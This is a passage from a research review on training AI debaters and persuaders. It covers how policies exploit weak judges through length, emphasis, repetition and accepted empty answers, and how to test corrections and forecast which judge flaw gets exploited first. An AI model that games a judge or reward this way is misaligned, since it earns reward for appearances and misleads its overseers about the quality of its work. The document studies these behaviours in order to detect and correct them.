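*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps to separate these explanations, although it tested debate without training any models. It measured judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. On programming problems and visual puzzles, adding a critic improved the score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairings of models, and not at all for the other two. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's position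 instead of summarising it.

The saturation argument explains the results with the stronger judge in the Wells runs better than those with the weaker Llama judge. The stronger judge was almost perfect from the start, so a critic had little to add. The Llama judge was much weaker than its critic, so the critic probably did have something to offer, but the checking seems to have failed because the judge was swayed by emotive condemnation.

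It is unclear why accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's unlimited runs when solutions in the Wells runs kept improving even as the judge got worse. When Bob wins almost every debate, correct and wrong solutions earn Alice nearly the same reward, which would explain why she stopped improving but not why she got worse. Training the shared model in one role may have disrupted the other, a possibility Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.

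The evidence from both studies fits the conclusion that debate training can reduce reward hacking when the judge can check the critic's claims and the critic can't win by writing more. Nobody has varied the word limit, the judge and the difficulty of the problems separately, so the contribution of each is still unknown.

### Persuaders with a capped penalty

*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) trained small language models to persuade another model, the persuadee, to accept a claim about a controversial issue. The claims came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The persuadee starts out opposed and argues back, but it isn't trained. It also takes the place of the judge, because the persuader's reward depends on how far the persuadee's opinion moves.

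After each exchange, the persuadee rates its agreement with the claim $Q$ and with the opposite claim $\neg Q$ on a scale from 0 to 4. The two ratings, $s(Q)$ and $s(\neg Q)$, give an agreement score between 0 and 1:

$$S=0.5+\frac{s(Q)-s(\neg Q)}{8}.$$

If agreement rises, the reward is the increase divided by the largest possible increase. On the Reddit claims, the persuadee used in training began at about $S=0.25$. From $S=0.25$, moving one rating by one step gives a reward of $0.125/0.75\approx0.17$.

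The prompt asked for arguments of at most 200 tokens. For an argument of $l$ tokens, the length penalty was

$$r_{\text{overlength}}=\max\!\Big(-0.5,\ \min\!\Big(0,\ -\frac{l-200}{200}\Big)\Big),$$

which counted towards the final reward with a weight of 0.1.

| Tokens in the argument | Penalty | Change in the final reward |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 260 | −0.30 | −0.030 |
| 300 | −0.50 | −0.050 |
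| 400 | −0.50 | −0.050 |

An argument of 260 tokens thus incurs a penalty of 0.3, and the penalty stops growing beyond 300 tokens. The largest penalty is less than a third of the reward for moving one rating by one step. If writing 400 tokens instead of 200 moved a rating by one step in just over 30% of exchanges, the added reward would offset the penalty on average.

The persuaders did not exploit this gap in any obvious way. Han and colleagues report that arguments stayed about the same length across their versions of the training. They ran no version without the penalty, so the instruction in the prompt may have been enough to control length. In the full method, the persuader's private planning grew longer during training. The persuadee never sees that planning, and the length penalty doesn't apply to it.

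That full method, ToMAP, gives the persuader a list of likely objections and a prediction of how strongly the persuadee holds each one. The table shows the average shift in agreement, in percentage points, after three turns by each side. The persuaders started from Qwen2.5-3B and trained only against Qwen2.5-7B.

| Persuader | Against Qwen2.5-7B | Against Llama 3.1 8B | Against Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
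| Before training | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |

Plain reinforcement learning made the persuader more effective against the model it trained on and against Llama, but less effective against Phi-4, a Microsoft model. Despite the length penalty, some of what it learned apparently worked only on certain models. But another persuader, which started from a small Llama model, improved against all three.

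The plain persuader also began to repeat itself. Up to 12% of the eight-token sequences in a turn had already appeared in the previous turn. The reward penalized repetition, but only for overlap above 10% and with the same weight of 0.1, so 12% overlap lowered the reward by only 0.002. ToMAP's persuaders repeated themselves less, perhaps because the list of objections gave them new things to discuss. In ten-turn conversations, the plain persuader's gains levelled off and then shrank, while ToMAP's kept growing.

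Unlike Bob's critiques, ToMAP's arguments did not become more emotive. According to GPT-4o's labels, they used less rhetoric and fewer appeals to authority or popular opinion after training, slightly more evidence, and more concessions, advance rebuttals and appeals to common ground. Han and colleagues describe this style as more logical and more attentive to the opponent. They did not check whether the evidence was accurate, and most of the topics have no correct answer to test the conclusions against.

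A concession can also be a tactic, which in their list of strategies means getting an opponent to accept a mild point and then leading the opponent towards a more controversial one. In 2023, the Claude 2 debater learned a stock opening that was a similar tactic.

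## Testing a correction before and during training

The DeepMind and Illinois projects can't show how their length limits changed the arguments, because neither trained a matching model without a limit. To find out whether a correction improves debaters or only changes how they win, a trainer needs a matching model trained without the correction.

### Comparing two trained policies

Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison is enough to identify which outcome in their classification has occurred. It uses the change between the two policies in true quality and in each spurious feature that the correction did not target.

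The proof is short because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by exactly these changes. The result matters mainly because no score computed on audit data alone can do the same job. The comparison uses only the two trained policies, so it works equally well for a length penalty, a reward model with two heads or a length term in DPO.

However, the trainer must be able to measure true quality and must have listed the spurious features. The trainer can measure quality using questions with known answers. But the list may be incomplete, so a good result can support, at most, the claim that there was no substitution among the listed features.

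Two trained policies will never have exactly the same averages, so Lamparth and colleagues ignore changes smaller than a noise band, such as 1.96 standard errors for a 95% test. They count a change outside the band in any feature as substitution, however many features the trainer tracks. With five independent features, a correction that changed none of them would still fail this test 23% of the time ($1-0.95^5$). They accept these false alarms to miss fewer real changes. A trainer can check a suspicious result by repeating the runs with new seeds.

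They also give four rules for anyone who claims a successful correction:

- Measure quality and the other features on texts from the optimised policy. Best-of-N or a short training run will do if a full one is too expensive.
- Track at least length, confidence and sycophancy, even if the correction targets only one of them.
- Report the spread of the rewards before and after, because ranking accuracy does not reveal a change of scale.
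- Repeat the comparison with at least two reference models from different families, and estimate the correction in a way that ignores differences in average reward between prompts.

They add that whatever measures true quality should not share the criteria of the reward, or it will tend to approve the same mistakes.

### What published methods have reported

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to establish a success by this standard.

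| Evidence about the trained or selected policy | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but the work did not track enough other features | 12 |
| No separate measurement of the correction's effect on quality | 13 |

For two of the five, quality fell only in retests by Lamparth and colleagues. The twelve include ODIN, FiMi-RM and Kim and colleagues' rewritten pairs. Some of the twelve may well be real successes, since a missing measurement isn't evidence of a problem.

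One of the five is the length term that Park and colleagues added to DPO. They described its effect on summary win rates as not statistically significant, but at $\beta=0.05$ the win rate fell from about 0.56 to about 0.45, which Lamparth and colleagues consider significant. Lamparth and colleagues seem to be right, since the gap is about 2.5 standard errors with 256 answers per model, although each figure comes from a single training run.

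Audit scores are still useful for discarding bad candidates. Wen and colleagues, whom Lamparth and colleagues cite, built ten reward models from data with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. The reward models' ranking accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the policies' results under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under PPO.

### Best-of-N as a cheap trial

Training a pair of debaters for every candidate correction would take a lot of compute. At Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies how to supervise AI systems, Gould and colleagues developed a trial that takes less. It applies best-of-N selection to both sides of a debate. Kenton and colleagues contrast Gould and colleagues' results with their own.

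For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged whether each solution was correct. The judge's score was the probability it gave to "yes" divided by the total probability it gave to "yes" and "no".

To simulate optimisation, rank the $K$ texts in a pool from worst to best for the player who is choosing. The probability that best-of-$n$ picks the text at rank $k$ is

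$$\Big(\frac{k}{K}\Big)^n-\Big(\frac{k-1}{K}\Big)^n.$$

The probability that best-of-n picks a given text can be calculated from the text's rank in the pool. In a pool of 50, for example, best-of-10 picks the top text 18% of the time. The calculation starts with the critic, who prefers critiques that lead the judge to score the solution low. Each solution's value is the judge's average score, weighted by the probability that the critic picks each critique. Applying the same formula to these values gives the probability that the proposer picks each solution, and the proposer's accuracy is the total probability of the correct ones. Researchers can therefore vary the selection pressure on each player separately without generating more text.

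The full procedure takes about 52,500 texts and $500 per question, nearly all of it for rebuttals. Solutions and critiques alone take 2,550 texts.

The 28 questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and formal proofs from miniF2F-Lean. Sonnet solved each one in at most 60% of its attempts. With no critic, stronger selection on the programming problems raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, so 20 samples were enough to overfit to the judge. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

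Adding a critic removed the over-fitting on the programming problems. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Choosing the best of ten critiques instead of a random one made almost no difference.

A follow-up comment on the post suggests that this happens because the trial averages the judge's score over many critiques, which provides most of the benefit even with an unoptimised critic. In one published example, the judge gave a wrong program a score of 0.59 after a weak critique and 0.00 after a strong one. The average, about 0.30, would already rank it below a correct program that scored 0.50.

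The null result is inconclusive because the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit. Optimising the critic did help on five of the ten programming problems, apparently because stronger critics found an input that made the program fail.

The strong critique in the published example also contains an error. The problem is to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a star with two arms of length one, the program's formula gives 6. The critique correctly rejects this result but gives the right answer as 4. The right answer is 5: one step out, one step back and an average of three more to reach the other arm. A false calculation therefore helped the judge reach the right verdict, and a trial that records only verdicts would count this as a success for the critic.

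Gould and colleagues also checked whether debate helped only because the models wrote more, by giving the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, while extra thinking did better on the proofs. This control equalises the amount of writing but doesn't vary the length of the critiques, so it doesn't test whether the judge favours long ones.

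### Scoring the same pool with an adjusted verdict

The trial could test a style correction by replacing the judge's score with an adjusted one. If $\ell(a,c)$ is the judge's log-odds for solution $a$ after critique $c$, the adjusted score is

$$\sigma\big(\ell(a,c)+\gamma\cdot(z(c)-\bar z)\big),$$

where $z(c)$ holds the style features of the critique, $\bar z$ their average before selection and $\gamma$ the amount by which each feature sways the judge towards the critic. The trainer would subtract the effect of the solution's own style in the same way.

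Suppose a 60-word critique leaves the solution with log-odds of 0.2 and a 150-word critique leaves it with −0.1. The critic picks the long one on raw scores. A length correction of 0.004 per word attributes 0.36 to the 90 extra words, which is more than the gap of 0.3. The critic therefore picks the short one on adjusted scores.

This requires no new debates, so a trainer can compare many corrections on the same pool. The trainer can also use the selection probabilities to calculate the average length, emphasis and accuracy of the chosen texts, which are needed to apply the theorem of Lamparth and colleagues.

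The trial would miss habits that are rare at first, because best-of-10 can make a text at most ten times as likely. A trick that appears in one critique in a thousand can reach at most one in a hundred. Training has no such limit, and in the earlier padding example it multiplied the odds of the padded version by 20. A larger $n$ gives stronger selection but noisier estimates. With 50 texts per pool, a best-of-10 average is about as noisy as an average over ten random texts, and a best-of-20 average is about as noisy as an average over five.

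Selection also treats each question separately, whereas a model in training can learn a trick on one question and use it on all the others. The critic is limited to what is already in the pool. So a correction that fails the trial is probably not worth training on, but one that passes may still fail in training.

### Predicting which flaw comes first

A trainer can also try to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a policy will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) did this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* for judges that compare an answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. Such judges sometimes accept answers with no real content, and the researchers studied 14 known types of these answers.

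Before training, the researchers measured how often the judge wrongly accepted each type of flaw on 471 problems. They also drew 4,000 answers from the starting policy to see how often it produced each type. Multiplying these two rates by the 256 answers in a training step gives the flaw's exposure, which is the expected number of times per step that the policy is rewarded for it.

In one run, the starting policy produced one type in 2.1% of its answers, and the judge accepted that type on 61% of problems. The policy produced another type in 0.6% of its answers, and the judge accepted it on 90% of problems. The first type had an exposure of 3.3 and the second had an exposure of 1.35. The policy exploited the first type before the second, even though the judge accepted the second more often.

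Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO in 36 main runs, using seven judges. The policy came to exploit the judge in 12 runs, and each time it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. Ranking flaws by the judge's rate of wrong acceptance alone would have identified that flaw in 6 of the 12 runs, and ranking them by the policy's starting rate alone would have identified it in 2.

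In four further runs, a filter rejected one type of answer. Lyu and colleagues recorded their forecasts in advance, and three of the forecasts were right. In two of these runs, the filter blocked the flaw that the policy had exploited first in the original run. The policy moved to a different flaw, with a delay of only 10 or 20 training steps. A trainer who corrected verdicts for length alone would fear a similar shift.

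The forecasts also held in all six runs where the researchers had planted just two flaws. They planted flaws by fine-tuning the model on examples before each run, because only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers had any of the 14 types of flaw. The results therefore don't show how such habits arise naturally. Exposure also doesn't predict what happens later, since in several runs a flaw that the judge accepted more often eventually overtook the first.

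Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The judge accepted about a fifth of the answers to these problems, so an accepted bad answer earned far more than its group's average and got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, where most answers earned a reward, an accepted bad answer got an advantage of only 0.7 to 0.8.

Nobody appears to have tried this in debate. A flaw there usually shifts a verdict instead of deciding it, so a natural substitute for the acceptance rate is the average reward that a flaw adds to an otherwise equal argument. The table uses invented figures for a critic.

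| Flaw | Share of starting critiques | Reward gained, raw verdict | Product, raw verdict | Product, after length correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 20% | 0.15 | 0.030 | 0 |
| Emphasis | 10% | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| False quotation | 1% | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The trainer would forecast that critics turn to padding under the raw verdict and to emphasis under the corrected one. The table applies only if emphatic critiques are no longer than others. If they are longer, the correction also reduces the reward for emphasis, so the trainer should remeasure each gain under the adjusted verdict. The measurement should include the opponent's reply, if there is one, because a flaw that the opponent can easily expose may gain nothing.

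### A test for debaters

A full test could use Kenton and colleagues' game, with a solver, a critic and a frozen judge. The correct answers should be known but used only for measurement. The solver should start out right about half the time, so that critics have real errors to find. All runs should have the same generous word limit, and the prompts should not mention length or style, because such instructions could themselves change the arguments.

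The only difference between the runs would be the reward.

| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Raw | The judge's share of votes for each side |
| Length penalty | The same, minus a fixed charge for each word a side writes |
| Length-adjusted | The share of votes after removing the measured effect of length from the log-odds |
| Multi-feature | The same, after also removing the effects of bold text, capitals, emphatic words and confident wording |

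Applying the rewriting test described earlier to one feature at a time would estimate these effects. The test's texts should come from problems that appear in neither training nor testing. Adding half a vote to each side would keep the log-odds of unanimous verdicts finite, at about 2.8 for eight votes to none. The raw condition should use the same smoothing.

The trainer should set the fixed length penalty so that arguments average about the same length as under the length-adjusted reward, which may take a few pilot runs. Otherwise, the two conditions would differ in the strength of the correction as well as the method. The trainer should also rescale all four rewards to the same spread on debates from before training. The algorithm should not divide by each group's standard deviation, because that can turn a trivial difference in length into a large difference in reward.

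With two starting models from different families and four seeds for each, the test needs 32 runs, and even that may be too few. If runs with the same reward differ by a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in final accuracy, comparing four runs with four others gives a noise band of about 2.8 points. That is larger than the 2.1 points by which the critic raised peak accuracy in the DeepMind runs. Eight seeds would narrow the band to about 2 points.

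Before these runs, the trainer would score one pool of solutions and critiques under all four rewards and record a prediction of which flaw will appear first in each condition. The training runs would then test these predictions as well as the corrections.

| Measure | How to take it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of correct solutions on new problems |
| Judge error | Share of wrong solutions accepted and share of correct ones rejected, reported separately |
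| Length | Words in the solution and in the critique, with hidden reasoning counted separately |
| Emphasis | Bold text, capitals and emphatic words per 100 words |
| Stated confidence | The solver's probability that its answer is right, compared with how often it is, plus a count of hedges in both sides' arguments |
| False quotation | Share of the critic's quotations that a program can't find in the solution |

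None of the four rewards penalises false quotation, so measuring how often debaters misquote can show whether they turn to a flaw that even the broadest correction doesn't cover. A program would not catch a false calculation like the one in the Arcadia example, so someone should also check a random sample of critiques by hand, without knowing which reward produced them. Checking by hand also gives the best chance of noticing a habit that nobody thought to measure.

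The trained debaters should face the original, untrained opponents as well as their own partners. Against its own partner, a solver might look worse only because the critic has improved. Using the same opponents in every condition rules out that explanation.

The trainer should repeat the measurements and the rewriting test during training, perhaps every 50 steps. If the judge's bias on current critiques has fallen from 0.004 to 0.002 per word, the original correction is now twice as large as it should be. The main runs should still keep the original correction, since one that changed halfway through would be hard to interpret, but a second set of runs could update it. In any condition, rising reward with falling accuracy is a sign that the debaters have begun to exploit the judge's remaining bias.

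The clearest sign of bias substitution would be a rise in emphasis, relative to the raw reward, under the length-adjusted reward but not under the multi-feature one. If the fixed penalty worked as well as the length-adjusted reward on every measure, there would be little reason to estimate the judge's bias. If accuracy fell under both, the trainer could repeat the length-adjusted runs at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the correction to find out whether the full correction was too large or the judge was right to favour the longer arguments.
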